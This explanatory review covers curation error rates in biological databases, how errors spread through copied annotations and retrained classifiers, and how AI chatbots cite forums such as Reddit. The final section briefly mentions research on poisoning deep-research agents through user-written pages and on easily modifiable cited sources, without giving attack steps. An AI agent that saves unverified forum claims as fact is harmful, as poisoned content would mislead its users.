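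Curators from the interaction databases disputed the findings. According to Keseler and colleagues, a recheck by Salwinski and colleagues corrected significant analytical errors in the estimates and found error rates of 3–9%, with an average of 3.8% (22 errors in 574). *Curating the innate immunity interactome* (Lynn, Chan and colleagues, 2010) gives a range of 2–9%, compared with the original claim of "close to 50%".

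Part of the gap comes from how the two groups define an error. Cusick and colleagues called only 25% of the yeast interactions substantiated. Another 40% appeared in the cited paper but lacked confirmation by a second method. Lynn and colleagues, who run their own interaction database, try to represent what the literature reports without judging the strength of the evidence, unless it is clearly insufficient. By that standard, an unconfirmed interaction is not a curation error. Cusick and colleagues also rejected a human interaction if one of the proteins came from another species, whereas Lynn and colleagues accept pairs of a human and a mouse molecule and have about 1,000 of them in their database.

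Cusick and colleagues also judged that 35% of the yeast interactions were not in the cited paper at all, so differing definitions of error do not fully explain the gap between estimates. Three years earlier, Reguly, Breitkreutz and colleagues (2006) had checked 4,111 interactions from much the same yeast collection one by one and found errors in about 4% (*Comprehensive curation and analysis of global interaction networks in Saccharomyces cerevisiae*). The samples differed, since Cusick and colleagues had deliberately chosen interactions with a single supporting paper. Reguly and colleagues were also checking their own work, and people who recheck their own entries are likely to read an ambiguous paper the same way twice. Even so, their figure is close to the corrected average of 3.8% and not far from the EcoCyc result. A few per cent is a better-supported estimate than 35% or 45% of how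 often expert curators misreport a paper.

In the human samples, 45% of interactions supported by one paper were wrong, compared with 8.5% of those supported by several. However, 38% of the individual records for the second group were wrong, where a record is one paper's support for one interaction. Most of the interactions were still judged correct because at least one of their records was correct. After the recheck, 40% of them no longer had two supporting papers, so citation counts had overstated the corroboration. In some cases, the databases had listed one paper under two identification numbers, which made it look like two sources.

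### Estimating errors without reading the papers

Reading papers is slow, so audits that depend on it stay small. Jones, Brown and Baumann (2007), in *Estimating the annotation error rate of curated GO database sequence annotations*, covered more than 300,000 curated Gene Ontology annotations from a March 2006 release without reading the papers. Proteins with similar sequences often do similar things, so their annotations should partly agree. Some of the disagreement reflects real biological differences, and the rest is error. To separate the two, Jones and colleagues deliberately added errors, measured how fast agreement fell, and used that rate to estimate how many errors were already there.

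Their measure of agreement between a protein and a similar one is

P = nₘ / nₐ

where nₐ is the number of terms attached to the similar protein and nₘ is how many of those terms the first protein also has. The procedure had four steps:

1. For each of 59,251 proteins, find others with similar sequences and keep the one whose annotations agree best.
2. Replace a random 2% of the terms on those similar proteins with errors and recalculate the average P. Do this 100 times, then repeat with 4%, 6% and so on up to 40%.
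3. Fit a straight line, P = B + mX, where X is the share of errors added, B the agreement with none added and m the (negative) slope.
4. Estimate M, the agreement that would remain if the original annotations had no errors, and extend the line back to that height.

The distance from zero to the point where the line reaches M is the estimated error rate:

E = (M − B) / |m|

Jones and colleagues did this separately for annotations that curators had inferred from sequence similarity, which are derived entries, and for all other curated annotations.

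| | Inferred from similarity | All others |
|---|---|---|
| B | 0.305 | 0.758 |
| m | −0.282 | −0.706 |
| M, by two methods | 0.442 and 0.443 | 0.882 and 0.851 |
| Estimated error rate | 49% | 13–18% |

For all curated annotations together, the estimate was 28–30%.

The error estimates depend on M, which nobody can observe. Jones and colleagues estimated M in two ways. In one, they assumed that two proteins with at least one term in common would agree completely if there were no errors. In the other, they assumed that Swiss-Prot annotations contain no errors, although they themselves cite an estimate that 33–43% of them are wrong. The two methods gave similar values, but this doesn't show that either assumption is true. The error estimates also changed with the level of sequence similarity required.

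The straight line probably exaggerates high error rates. Some of the added errors landed on terms that were already wrong, so agreement fell more slowly than it would have from an error-free start. For annotations inferred from similarity, a drop from 0.442 to 0.305 is a 31% loss of agreement. If errors strike terms at random, that implies an error rate of 31%, and the same calculation gives 11–14% for the other annotations. The exact figures are therefore doubtful, but on either calculation the error rate for annotations inferred from similarity is two to four times that of the others. *Biological databases in the age of generative artificial intelligence* (2025) reports misannotation rates of up to 80% for some groups of enzymes.

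Even the lower figures are several times the error rate in EcoCyc, because the two methods count different things. Jones and colleagues accepted only exact matches, so agreement fell when a correct term was more general than its counterpart or when a curator had never added a term. Validators checking a paper for a stated fact would not have counted either case as an error.

### Judging Wikidata's references

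Wikidata holds conflicting claims, so the quality of its references matters. Amaral and colleagues judged 2,310 references from an April 2020 copy of Wikidata, 385 in each of six languages. They used scripts to check many of the references that led to machine-readable data. For most of the others, five paid crowd workers checked each reference, and the researchers generally took the majority answer.

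A reference was relevant if the page stated the claim or let a reader conclude that it was true. For ease of access, workers rated from 0 to 4 how easily they could find the information. Authority was harder to crowdsource, so workers only identified the type of author and publisher, and the researchers used a table based on Wikipedia's rules for reliable sources to decide whether the page was authoritative.

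Of the references, 91.7% were relevant and 78% scored 3 or 4 for ease of access. 67.0% were authoritative and 30.2% were not. The workers could not judge the authority of the remaining 2.8% because they could not open the page.

Relevance and authority often conflicted. When somebody had imported a claim from Wikipedia, links to the source page were relevant 98% of the time and were the easiest to use, but Wikipedia does not count as an authoritative source. References with an ordinary web address were relevant 90% of the time. The figure was 26% when a reference only named its source, such as a database, and the researchers had to use that source's general web address. The database may well contain the fact, but a reader is unlikely to find it from the front page.

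These percentages do not describe Wikidata as a whole. Japanese references made up a sixth of the sample but only about 0.19% of the references in Wikidata, where English dominates. Since 91% of the English references were authoritative and only 52% of the Japanese ones, the overall share of authoritative references is probably well above 67%. But Amaral and colleagues sampled only working links, about 87% of those they tried. If dead links are equally common in all six languages and count as failures, the share of references that both open and support the claim drops to about 80%.

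They also tested each reference against only one claim, though one reference to an astronomical catalogue supports more than 1.5 million claims. An error in that reference would matter far more than its weight in the sample. And 23% of Wikidata's claims had no reference to test, although some did not need one.

### Automatic checks and newer audits

CIViC is a public database of what particular mutations mean for cancer patients. Anyone can submit an entry, but a small team of editors must review each one, and they cannot keep up. *Evaluating Language Models for Biomedical Fact-Checking* (Reisle, Grisdale and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built to help them. One model selects the passages of the cited paper that seem relevant to an entry's claim. A language model then classifies the passages as supporting the claim, refuting it or providing too little information. The system needs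 the full text because 61% of CIViC's clinically relevant claims depend on results or tables that the abstract leaves out.

The best of the language models was a small open one that Reisle and colleagues had trained for the task. It answered 89% of the test cases correctly, some of which were artificial errors. Experts who labelled such cases agreed 77.9% of the time, and nearly all their disagreements were about whether the evidence was sufficient. Experts may therefore also disagree about some of the cases the model got wrong.

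Reisle and colleagues then ran the system three times on each real entry and flagged any entry that got an unexpected answer. They reviewed a sample of 90 entries by hand and found that seven (7.8%) were wrong. The error rate was 28.6% among flagged entries and 3.9% among the rest. Editors who reviewed only the flagged 15.6% would have found 57.2% of the errors. These percentages work out to four errors among 14 flagged entries and three among the other 76, so another sample could easily give a very different result. The sample also mixed accepted entries with submissions, so 7.8% is a poor comparison for EcoCyc's 1.40%.

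In a cleaner database, most of the flags would be false alarms. Suppose 16 of 1,000 facts are wrong, as in the audit by Keseler and colleagues, and a checker is right 89% of the time about correct and incorrect facts alike. It would flag 14 of the 16 errors along with 108 correct facts, so about nine in ten flags would be mistaken. Such a checker can reduce the number of entries an editor has to review, but a system that deleted every flagged entry would delete mostly correct ones.

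*Automated assessment of biological database assertions using the scientific literature* (Bouadjenek, Zobel and Verspoor, 2019) describes an earlier tool that checked claims without relying on the cited paper. It used papers that mention both things a claim connects, such as a gene and a disease, and looked at how often the two appeared in the same sentence and which words appeared with them. It correctly judged 89% of gene–disease claims and 79% of protein interactions. This approach can cast doubt on a claim that its own source supports but other papers do not. It may also accept a mistake that many papers repeat.

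Caspi, Wilson-Mortier and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of the impact of manual curation in BioCyc*, measured what curators change. Most databases in BioCyc, the collection that includes EcoCyc, start from automatic annotations. In ten bacterial genomes, curators had renamed 6,753 of 26,126 proteins. Caspi and colleagues examined 1,907 of the new names and found that about half changed the stated function, while the rest only tidied the wording. They estimate that curation changed the stated function of 13% of the proteins in an average genome. The figure was 5.3% for a strain of *Streptococcus pneumoniae* that another laboratory had already curated and 22.7% for a strain of *Staphylococcus aureus*.

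The 13% is not quite an error rate for automatic annotation. It includes proteins that had no stated function until a curator supplied one, and it leaves out mistakes that nobody could correct because no laboratory had published an experiment on the protein. It also does not measure how many errors remained after the curators finished.

### What a check against the source misses

An audit that starts from existing entries cannot find missing ones. Reguly and colleagues compared their yeast collection with three other databases, using papers that at least one of the others had also covered. Their own collection lacked 5–20% of the interactions, and the others lacked 36–50%. Omissions may have been more common than false entries, even in the best of these collections. *Interactive tools for functional annotation of bacterial genomes* (2024) looked at 32 papers from late 2016 that described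 what a protein does. More than seven years later, no curated Swiss-Prot entry cited any of them, though in 16 cases a curated database covered the protein or a nearly identical one.

A claim can also be too general. If a paper shows that a protein is a serine/threonine kinase and the curator records only that it is a kinase, the entry is correct and passes the audit. Keseler and colleagues point out that such errors can build up even if no one edits the entries. When a vocabulary gains more specific terms, an annotation that was once as specific as possible becomes too general.

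The largest gap is between being faithful to a source and being true. Let f be the share of entries that report their sources correctly and s the share of the sources' claims that are true. If entries that misreport a source are almost never right by luck, then

share of entries that are true ≈ f × s

Keseler and colleagues estimated f at about 98.4%. If 90% of the published claims were true, about 89% of the entries would be true. If an agent copied perfectly from a forum where half the claims were true, half of its entries would be true. In the earlier database example, the entry "A forum user thinks the project moved to PostgreSQL" would be faithful whichever database the project used. The agent's unhedged entry, "The project uses PostgreSQL", might fail a strict check against the hedged comment even if it was true.

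In 2008 the database IntAct accepted about 700 protein interactions from one peer-reviewed study. After publication, the researchers discovered that a data-management error had effectively randomised a third of them. The curators had recorded the data faithfully, so a check against the original paper would have found nothing wrong. According to *Merging and scoring molecular interactions utilising existing community standards* (2015), the randomised interactions consistently scored low under a method that rewards confirmation by other experiments. However, that analysis came after the researchers had reported the mistake, and a genuine discovery would also lack confirmation at first.

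Sometimes the source was reasonable when it appeared, but later work overturned it. Biologists long took the human protein STK19 for a kinase involved in cancer signalling, but it has no kinase activity and instead helps to repair DNA. Keseler and colleagues leave open whether an entry that correctly cites a superseded paper is an error. *Empowering biological knowledgebases* (2026) warns that superseded findings persist in language models because the older literature often outweighs the corrections. A model that checks entries against what it learned in training may therefore confirm claims that specialists have abandoned, which could make those entries harder to correct.

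## How errors spread when entries are copied: models and long-term measurements

An audit measures the share of wrong entries on one date, but how that share changes over the years depends largely on copying. Laboratories have tested only a tiny fraction of known proteins, so most entries in protein databases take their description from a similar protein already in the database, and that description may itself be a copy. An agent that summarises its notes, and later summarises the summaries, creates the same kind of chain.

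### The Gilks model

Walter Gilks and colleagues published a probabilistic model of these chains in 2002. *The impact of transitive annotation on the training of taxonomic classifiers* (Muralidharan, Fox and Pop, 2024) describes the model's copying rule. Each new sequence receives the label of the most similar sequence in the database. That label can be wrong because the two proteins do different things despite their similarity, or because the older label was already wrong. Later entries can then copy the error. Under these assumptions, accuracy falls as the database grows.

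Gilks, Audit and colleagues (2005), in *Percolation of annotation errors through hierarchically structured protein sequence databases*, applied the theory to databases arranged in levels and drew conclusions about the quality of each level. Schnoes, Brown and colleagues (2009), in *Annotation Error in Public Databases*, summarize the results of error propagation models, in which a database that starts with enough errors can deteriorate significantly through copying alone. *Clustering the annotation space of proteins* (2005) repeats a warning that errors may spread at an exponential rate as databases grow. This is less alarming if it refers to the number of errors, since a database that grows exponentially with a constant error rate also gains errors exponentially, so the share of wrong entries is the more useful figure.

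### A simplified version with numbers

The following model is much cruder than Gilks's and is only an illustration. Suppose a share q of new entries are originals, based on an experiment or a paper, and a share a of these originals are wrong. The rest of the new entries are copies, each made from an existing entry picked at random. A copy is always wrong if its source is wrong, and if its source is right, a copying error makes it wrong with probability b.

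Let e be the current share of wrong entries. A new copy is then wrong with probability e + (1 − e)b, and a new entry of either kind is wrong with probability

qa + (1 − q)(e + (1 − e)b)

The error rate stops changing when new entries are wrong exactly as often as existing ones. Setting the expression equal to e and solving gives the long-run rate E:

E = (qa + (1 − q)b) / (1 − (1 − q)(1 − b))

In this example, a is 1.58%, the error rate that Keseler and colleagues found in their audit of two genome databases. The example also assumes that 10% of entries are originals and that copying introduces errors into 5% of correct entries; both of these values are invented. The numerator is then 0.0466 and the denominator 0.145, so about 32% of entries are wrong, even though curators misreport fewer than 2% of papers.

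If copies may be made only from originals, each copy is wrong with probability a + (1 − a)b, or 6.5%, and the error rate for the whole database is about 6%. The improvement comes only from shorter chains of copies. Under random copying, the average entry is (1 − q)/q = 9 copies away from an original, and the chance that an entry is still right after n copies is (1 − a)(1 − b)ⁿ, which is 93.5% after one copy and 59% after ten.

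| Change to the example | Long-run error rate |
|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| Every original is correct | 31% |
| Copying spoils 1% of correct entries instead of 5% | 9.7% |
| Half of new entries are originals instead of a tenth | 6.3% |
| Copies come only from originals | 6.0% |

Perfecting the originals hardly helps, because nearly all the errors arise during copying.

The long-run rate also takes a long time to arrive. If a database starts with N₀ entries and an error rate of e₀, its rate at N entries is approximately

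E − (E − e₀)(N₀/N)^0.145

where 0.145 is the denominator from before. A database that began with nothing but originals would have an error rate of about 10% after growing tenfold and 21% after growing a thousandfold. An early audit would therefore find a fairly clean store whose copying rule was already going to ruin it.

The illustration is greatly simplified. Real programs copy from similar entries rather than random ones, and they make more mistakes with some kinds of protein than with others. The illustration also assumes that nobody corrects errors, which is close to the truth for some databases.

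### Errors in 37 enzyme families

Schnoes and colleagues measured the result of years of copying. Enzymes are proteins that speed up particular chemical reactions. Biologists group related enzymes into superfamilies, whose members share part of their chemistry, and divide these into families, whose members all carry out the same reaction by the same mechanism. Families within a superfamily are easy to confuse. Schnoes and colleagues chose 37 families, from six superfamilies, that had extensive experimental evidence, and collected 7,255 sequences that four databases assigned to those families.

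An annotation counted as an error if its sequence failed any of four tests. The sequence had to match the known patterns of the superfamily, match those of the family, contain the parts of the protein that the reaction requires, and score well enough against experts' hand-built statistical model of the family.

In Swiss-Prot, the reviewed part of UniProt, the error rate was close to 0% for most families. In the other three databases, the average rates for the superfamilies ranged from about 5% to 63%. Two of these databases, TrEMBL and the NR collection of GenBank (a US archive of genetic sequences), hold mostly automatic annotations. The third, KEGG, describes metabolic pathways, and Schnoes and colleagues included it to see whether errors had reached a database further downstream. In the enolase superfamily, the rates were 24% in NR and 22% in both TrEMBL and KEGG. One would expect such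 similar rates if the databases had copied entries from each other, and many of the sequences and annotations were in fact identical.

Error rates varied widely around the averages. Within the enolase superfamily, the error rate in NR ranged from 0% for one family to 90% for another. Ten of the 37 families had a rate above 80% in at least one database. Swiss-Prot did not always have a clear advantage. For the terpene cyclases, its error rate was 4%, compared with 5% in NR and 3% in KEGG.

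The tests were fairly reliable. Other researchers later established the function of 27 of the sequences by experiment, and the tests had classified 26 of them correctly. But the families were harder than most, and Schnoes and colleagues warn against applying their rates to whole databases. They also ignored words such as "predicted" and "likely" in front of a function, because databases use them inconsistently. Some of the annotations they counted as wrong had therefore been marked as uncertain.

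About 85% of the errors in NR were overpredictions, in which the annotation was more specific than the evidence allowed. For example, a protein might clearly belong to the enolase superfamily, while the database named a particular reaction that it does not carry out. Copying can also remove a necessary qualifier. Some entries described a protein as a "mandelate racemase/muconate lactonizing enzyme", which looks like a single enzyme that carries out two reactions. No such enzyme exists in that superfamily. The phrase names a structural unit that many different enzymes share, but the word "domain" was lost when the description was copied from one database to another. Schnoes and colleagues did not count these entries as errors.

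Almost none of the NR sequences deposited in 1993 had a wrong annotation, compared with about 40% of those deposited in 2005. Copying would produce such a rise, but so would a shift from laboratories that studied one gene at a time to projects that annotated whole genomes by program. Schnoes and colleagues found more direct signs of copying when they linked similar sequences in a network and tracked its growth year by year. A single protein with a wrong label often gained neighbours with the same wrong label. One protein labelled as a mandelate racemase almost certainly carries out a different reaction, and 11 close relatives had the same label. This does not prove copying, because the records seldom showed where a label came from, and one program making the same mistake 12 times would leave the same pattern.

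Swiss-Prot is a useful check on the simplified model. Muralidharan and colleagues cite a count in which only 6,835 of more than 200,000 Swiss-Prot enzyme entries had a function confirmed by experiment. This makes q about 3%, for which the formula gives an error rate of about 60%. The measured rate was near zero for most of the 37 families. These families are better studied than most, which explains some of the gap. Even so, a database made up almost entirely of derived entries can remain accurate if curators control which sources they use and how they derive entries from them.

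### When laboratories retest the labels

The largest error rate from a laboratory check is for EC 1.1.3.15, the number under which the BRENDA database lists enzymes that oxidise certain small acids. According to *Annotating the microbial dark matter with HiFi-NN* (2025), Rembeza and Engqvist screened 122 representative sequences from this class and inferred that at least 78% of its members were mislabelled. They also found that a structural feature typical of the real enzymes was becoming rarer in the class, and suggested that the share of wrong labels had since risen to at least 87%.

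HiFi-NN's developers used the program, which predicts a protein's reaction from its sequence, on the 2017 and 2019 members of the class. It did not assign the expected label to 86% and 90% of them, respectively. This agrees with the earlier estimate but does not prove that the expected labels are wrong, and the developers note that the program's alternative labels may be wrong too. The 78% rate for this one class is also weak evidence about other classes, because researchers tend to retest labels that already look suspicious.

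### Following a mistake from entry to entry

Most wrong labels look like any other label, so it is hard to tell whether a mistake was copied or made again independently. Misspellings are easier to trace. In *Annotation inconsistencies beyond sequence similarity-based function prediction*, Promponas, Iliopoulos and Ouzounis (2015) found 99 protein entries whose description contained "Putaitve" instead of "Putative". Sixty-two of them fell into eight groups of similar proteins, which suggests that programs had copied the description from one protein to the next. But six of the eight groups came from a single genome project, so some of the spread probably happened inside one team's software before the entries became public.

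Curators later corrected many of the early entries, but *Propagation, detection and correction of errors using the sequence database network* (Goudey, Geard and colleagues, 2022) reports that the misspelling was still in 83 records in GenBank and 46 in RefSeq, a selection of sequences that its maintainers annotate afresh. A misspelling does no harm, but it is also about the easiest error to find and fix, since anyone can search for it and no expert will argue that it is correct.

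Promponas and colleagues traced a more serious mistake. In May 2010 a database released an entry for a fungal protein that seemed to consist of two parts. One belonged to the nuclear pore, the channel into and out of the cell nucleus, and the other was aconitase, a metabolic enzyme. The aconitase part was probably an artefact of assembling the genome from short fragments, since no data on gene activity supported it. Between November 2012 and April 2014, four new entries appeared for related nuclear pore proteins in other fungi. They took over the aconitase description from the first entry, although none of these proteins has a part that resembles the enzyme.

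*Biological databases in the age of generative artificial intelligence* describes a group of enzymes that were assigned the wrong function after a misreading in the 1990s. The error persisted for more than 20 years in both publications and databases. A curator can cite a paper containing such an error in good faith. The new entry then looks like an original because it has a reference, but it is based only on a copy.

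### Why corrections do not reach the copies

Schnoes and colleagues randomly sampled 111 of the 1,112 NR sequences they had found to be misannotated and checked whether anyone had since corrected them. The functional annotation was unchanged for 107 (96%) and corrected for three, and one sequence no longer had one.

Part of the reason is that only the submitter of a GenBank record can correct it, because GenBank is an archive meant to preserve what researchers submitted. Submitters move on to other projects and have little reason to return to old records. RefSeq's maintainers own their records and can update them, and UniProt's curators can update theirs.

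Even an attentive owner cannot correct copied errors alone. Goudey and colleagues distinguish two ways in which one record can depend on another. A gene record may generate a protein record in the same group of databases, and updates usually pass automatically from the first to the second. A record's description may also have been copied from a similar record. Databases often do not store this second kind of link, so corrections to the original do not reach the copies. The wrong copies remain, and new entries can copy from them.

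Goudey and colleagues examined 123 million bacterial records in GenBank to find out how often annotations are linked to their sources. About 73% of the records contained structured information on where the annotation came from. Of these, 10%, or about 9 million, cited a record that its owners had since removed or merged with another. These annotations may still be correct, because databases also remove duplicates, but they show that a source can disappear without any effect on the entries that relied on it. The count excludes sources that still exist but have changed. Many references did not include the version of the record cited, so nobody can tell whether the annotation reflects the source before or after a correction.

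Free text has the same problem. Bell, Collison and Lord (2013), in *Can Inferred Provenance and Its Visualisation Be Used to Detect Erroneous Annotation?*, studied individual sentences in UniProt entries and found that curators reuse them heavily, often without saying so. A reader may therefore be unable to find out which entry a sentence first appeared in. Bell and colleagues tried to reconstruct a sentence's path from where it was reused, which works only if nobody rewords it. The method would fail as soon as an agent summarised the sentence in its own words.

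Copied entries lose information about their uncertainty as well as their source. Annotation programs often calculate a confidence score for each label, but databases rarely store it, so the next program treats a weak guess as a fact.

When there is no record of how a label was copied, researchers can sometimes estimate how distant the labelled protein is from one that was tested. Goudey and colleagues took 10.6 million bacterial proteins with an enzyme label and compared each with the nearest protein for which an experiment had confirmed the same label. For 19% of them, about 2 million, fewer than 35% of the positions in the two sequences matched. Similarity that low gives little reason to trust the label, and they suggest annotating these proteins again. The method finds weakly supported entries but does not identify their source. It also misses wrong labels on proteins that closely resemble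 a tested one, which are the usual mistake in a superfamily.

The Gene Ontology's phylogenetic annotations show how links to experiments help curators correct inherited errors. *A compendium of human gene functions derived from evolutionary modelling* (Feuermann, Mi and colleagues, 2025) describes 68,667 annotations for human genes, 62% of which curators inferred from related genes. Every month, software compares the set with the latest release and removes any annotation that has lost its experimental support. Curators of other databases also send in corrections, including nearly 600 requests from the fission yeast database PomBase over seven years. Curators correct the evolutionary model rather than a single entry, so one correction reaches all the genes that inherited the mistake.

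### Measuring reliability from successive releases

Audits need experts who read papers. Škunca, Altenhoff and Dessimoz (2012), in *Quality of Computationally Inferred Gene Ontology Annotations*, found a way to use experiments that other people had already done. They compared an old release of the annotations with one three years younger and checked what had happened to each unreviewed electronic annotation. If the newer release had an experimental annotation that supported it, they counted it as confirmed. If a new annotation with the modifier NOT contradicted it, they counted it as rejected. Some annotations had simply disappeared, and the rest were unchanged. Reliability is then

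confirmed / (confirmed + rejected + removed)

The calculation excludes unchanged annotations because nobody has learned anything new about them. An annotation replaced by a more specific one does not count as removed, because the new term implies the old one.

The formula includes removals because explicit rejections are rare. Suppose half of 1,000 annotations are true. In three years, experiments confirm 20% of the true ones (100 confirmations), and only 1% of the false ones receive a NOT (five rejections). Without removals, the reliability would be 100/105, or 95%, although half of the annotations are false. The other 495 false annotations would count as unchanged and have no effect.

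Counting removals creates the opposite problem, because curators and programs also remove correct annotations. Škunca and colleagues compared the releases of January 2008 and January 2011 and found an average reliability of 0.52 for electronic annotations and 0.33 for those that curators had made without direct experimental evidence. The second figure was low mostly because of one evidence code, for reviewed computational analyses. Curators had withdrawn many mouse annotations with this code because they doubted some of the papers behind them. Without that code, the second figure rose to 0.58, higher than the figure for electronic annotations.

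Feuermann and colleagues used the same method on their human annotations, and the result depends heavily on whether removals count as errors. Between October 2019 and March 2022, new experiments confirmed 2,354 of the older annotations. Only 54 of the 11,102 new experimental annotations were negative. Three of these contradicted an older annotation, but none of the three objections held up on review. If only explicit rejections counted as errors, the reliability would have been 100%. But curators had also removed 4,809 annotations, and if all of those had been errors, the reliability would have been 33%.

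Feuermann and colleagues therefore reviewed a random sample of 500 removed annotations. Seven were wrong, 20 were uncertain, and the rest were correct but redundant or uninformative. Applied to all the removals, these rates give about 67 errors if the uncertain annotations are counted as correct and 260 if they are counted as wrong, for a reliability of 97% or 90%. This estimate is far more informative than either extreme, though the reviewers were judging their own project's work. It does not cover false annotations that no experiment has tested and no curator has removed.

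This is a reason to put less confidence in the absolute values that Škunca and colleagues reported, since their calculation counts every removal as a rejection, whatever the reason. Comparisons over time are safer, as long as removal policies stay similar. Between 2006 and 2011, the reliability of electronic annotations rose steadily while their number grew exponentially, the opposite of what the random-copying model predicts. This is probably because the programs that produced the annotations did not copy from each other's output. Most of them relied on keywords and protein signatures that curators maintain, so the chains of copying stayed short. Reliability also differed considerably between methods, even though the Gene Ontology gives them all the same evidence code. Škunca and colleagues recommended separate codes, because many users ignore the field that names the method.

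### Labels from trained models

Newer programs learn from all the labelled examples at once instead of copying from one similar entry. *Limitations of current machine learning models in predicting enzymatic functions* (2025) examined what leading models of this kind predicted for more than 450 *E. coli* proteins of unknown function. The models mostly failed to predict anything new. They also made basic logical errors that human annotators avoid by using other biological knowledge. If somebody deposits such predictions without marking them as predictions, they become training data for the next model.

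Much of the training data already consists of predictions. *GAC-BiT-CNN* (2026) presents a model that recognises methyltransferases, enzymes that attach a small chemical group to other molecules. Only 5.7% of the positive examples used to train and test it came from the reviewed database Swiss-Prot. Its developers point out that random mistakes in the labels act as noise and usually lower a model's measured performance, whereas systematic mistakes can teach it to reproduce the programs that made the labels. A model that had learned such systematic mistakes would score well on a test set with the same mistakes. The developers also tested their model on a separate set of curated proteins, but that set overlapped with the original data.

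Muralidharan and colleagues tested what happens when a classifier is trained on its own output. They used a well-established program that assigns bacteria to a genus by counting short fragments of one gene. In their clearest example, they generated an artificial sequence lying between two genera, *Dialister* and *Allisonella*. The classifier labelled it *Allisonella*, and they added it to the training data under that label, with no new evidence to support it. After retraining, the classifier labelled as *Allisonella* 1,596 of the 1,811 sequences it had previously assigned to *Dialister*.

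The effect in this example was unusually large. When Muralidharan and colleagues added 995 real sequences one at a time, each changed about 233 of more than 112,000 labels on average. These sequences were also atypical, because each had a close neighbour in another genus. Sequences near the boundary between two genera and sequences from genera with few training examples tended to cause more changes, but both correlations were weak. Some of the changed labels were far from the boundary. Of 238 added sequences that lay between *Streptococcus* and *Lactococcus*, 233 caused at least one other sequence to be assigned to a different phylum, a division of bacteria several levels above the genus.

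The simplified model assumes that each copying error is independent and affects only one entry. Retraining breaks that assumption because a single added example can change hundreds of labels in the same direction. The resulting entries would agree, but their agreement would not be evidence that they are correct.

*Biological databases in the age of generative artificial intelligence* judges that database errors have had a limited overall effect on biology so far, perhaps because errors cancel out, correct data outweigh them or careful researchers catch them in follow-up experiments. It adds that such experiments are expensive and that few people have tried to measure the damage. It also notes that no available tool can recognise computer-generated data, so databases depend on submitters to declare it.

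If somebody finds an error in the training data, then to undo the mistake the maintainers need to know which predictions depended on it. A label saying that a program produced an entry would not give them that information. They could trace a copied entry through one link to its source, but a trained model's prediction may depend to some degree on every training example, and measuring the influence of any one example is still a research problem.

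## What deployed AI systems take from forums, blogs and wikis

The database example began when an agent opened a forum thread. Outsiders seldom see all the text a deployed system reads, so researchers mostly count citations, the links a chatbot shows with its answer. A citation shows that the system found a page and used it at least as a reference, but not that the model treated its claims as true or that an agent saved anything from it.

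### How often chatbots cite user-written sites

Reddit, a discussion site divided into topical forums called subreddits, is the largest informal source in most counts. Much of the data comes from companies that advise brands on how to appear in AI answers. These companies repeatedly send questions to chatbots and record the links in the answers. Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations* (2026) reports figures from one such company, Promptwatch, and Brandlight's *The August Citation Shift* (2026) gives figures from another.

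Academic researchers have covered fewer questions but describe their methods more fully. For *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) sent 651 questions about home internet in the United States to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity every day for 90 days. For *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) at Cornell Tech tested research agents, which run many searches and then write a report with sources. They gave the agents 176 questions on topics such as cancelling a subscription or choosing antivirus software.

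| Who counted | Period | System | Share of citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promptwatch, in Axios | 18 July–7 August 2026 | ChatGPT Search | Reddit: 3.83% |
| Brandlight | 9 August 2026 | ChatGPT, questions from three industries | Reddit: 1.94% |
| Chen and Koudas | 24 June–21 September 2026 | Gemini | Reddit: 13% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Published in 2026 | Gemini Deep Research | Eight user-written platforms: 12.1% |
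| Zhang and colleagues | Published in 2026 | OpenAI Deep Research | The same eight platforms: 0.4% |

In the Cornell count, Wikipedia and four other platforms together supplied about 1.2% of Gemini Deep Research's citations.

The figures in the table differ partly because the questions covered different subjects. For questions about home internet, 64% of ChatGPT's citations were to the providers' own websites. For questions about Japan's 2026 election, *VoteGEO-Bench* (2026) found that 46–61% of the citations in four AI search tools were to the press. *Exposing Citation Vulnerabilities in Generative Engines* (2025) used twenty political questions and, according to Zhang and colleagues' summary, found that outsiders could easily have modified 7–30% of the sources that GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash cited.

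How often a chatbot cites Reddit can also depend on whether researchers use a browser or an API, the interface that other programs use. AI Productivity's *AI Chatbots Cite Reddit 17-44% of the Time in Browsers* summarises a test by Anthony Lee with 120 requests for product recommendations. In a browser, 17–44% of the answers cited Reddit, but ChatGPT and Perplexity never cited it through their APIs. Chen and Koudas used APIs and small models, so their figures may be a poor guide to what people see on the ChatGPT website. Lee's percentages can't go into the table because they are shares of answers rather than of links. If every answer had ten links and one led to Reddit, Reddit would appear in 100% of answers but receive 10% of citations.

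Citations also leave out pages that a system read but didn't link to. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Often Retrieves But Rarely Cites Reddit Pages, Data Shows* describes an analysis by the marketing-software company Ahrefs of 1.4 million ChatGPT prompts. ChatGPT cited about half of the pages it retrieved, but only 1.93% of those that came from a dedicated Reddit source. Far more forum text may therefore enter a model's context window than the citations suggest. For an agent with a knowledge store, the number of pages retrieved matters more than the number cited, because the agent could save a claim from a page it never cites.

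### The fall in ChatGPT's Reddit citations in August 2026

The marketing firm Foundation reports an analysis, based partly on about 7 million real prompts from January to late May 2026, in which Reddit had regained first place among the sites that ChatGPT cited. Reddit's share later fell by 86%, according to Promptwatch, from 3.83% to an average of 0.52% between 14 and 17 August.

Brandlight's data show much the same thing. Across the three industries in its data, Reddit's share of ChatGPT citations went from 1.94% to 0.21% in the week to 16 August. ChatGPT gave many more links in total that week, which by itself would lower any one site's share, but the number of Reddit links also fell, from 1,408 to 270.

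Brandlight concludes that only ChatGPT changed, but its figures for Google's AI search compare total citations rather than citations to Reddit, which weakens the evidence. According to Promptwatch, Reddit citations also fell by 11% in Google's AI Overviews and by 31% in its AI Mode, though far less than in ChatGPT.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows why Reddit's share of ChatGPT citations fell. A change in the background searches ChatGPT writes before it answers could explain it. On 8 August, the share of these searches limited to a single website jumped from 0.37% to 16.8%, and such a search cannot return results from any other site. However, Search Engine Journal's *Why Reddit’s ChatGPT Citation Drop Isn’t Fully Explained* points out that the dates fit poorly. Reddit's share slipped from the high 3% range to the mid 2% range on 8 August, but the larger fall came six days later, when the share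 of single-site searches was steady. Promptwatch has not ruled out a fault in its data collection. In *ChatGPT search now uses the site:operator at scale*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reports that he found no new instruction to avoid Reddit in ChatGPT's system prompt, the hidden text that guides the model's behavior. He also warns that Promptwatch's figures cover only the prompts it tracks.

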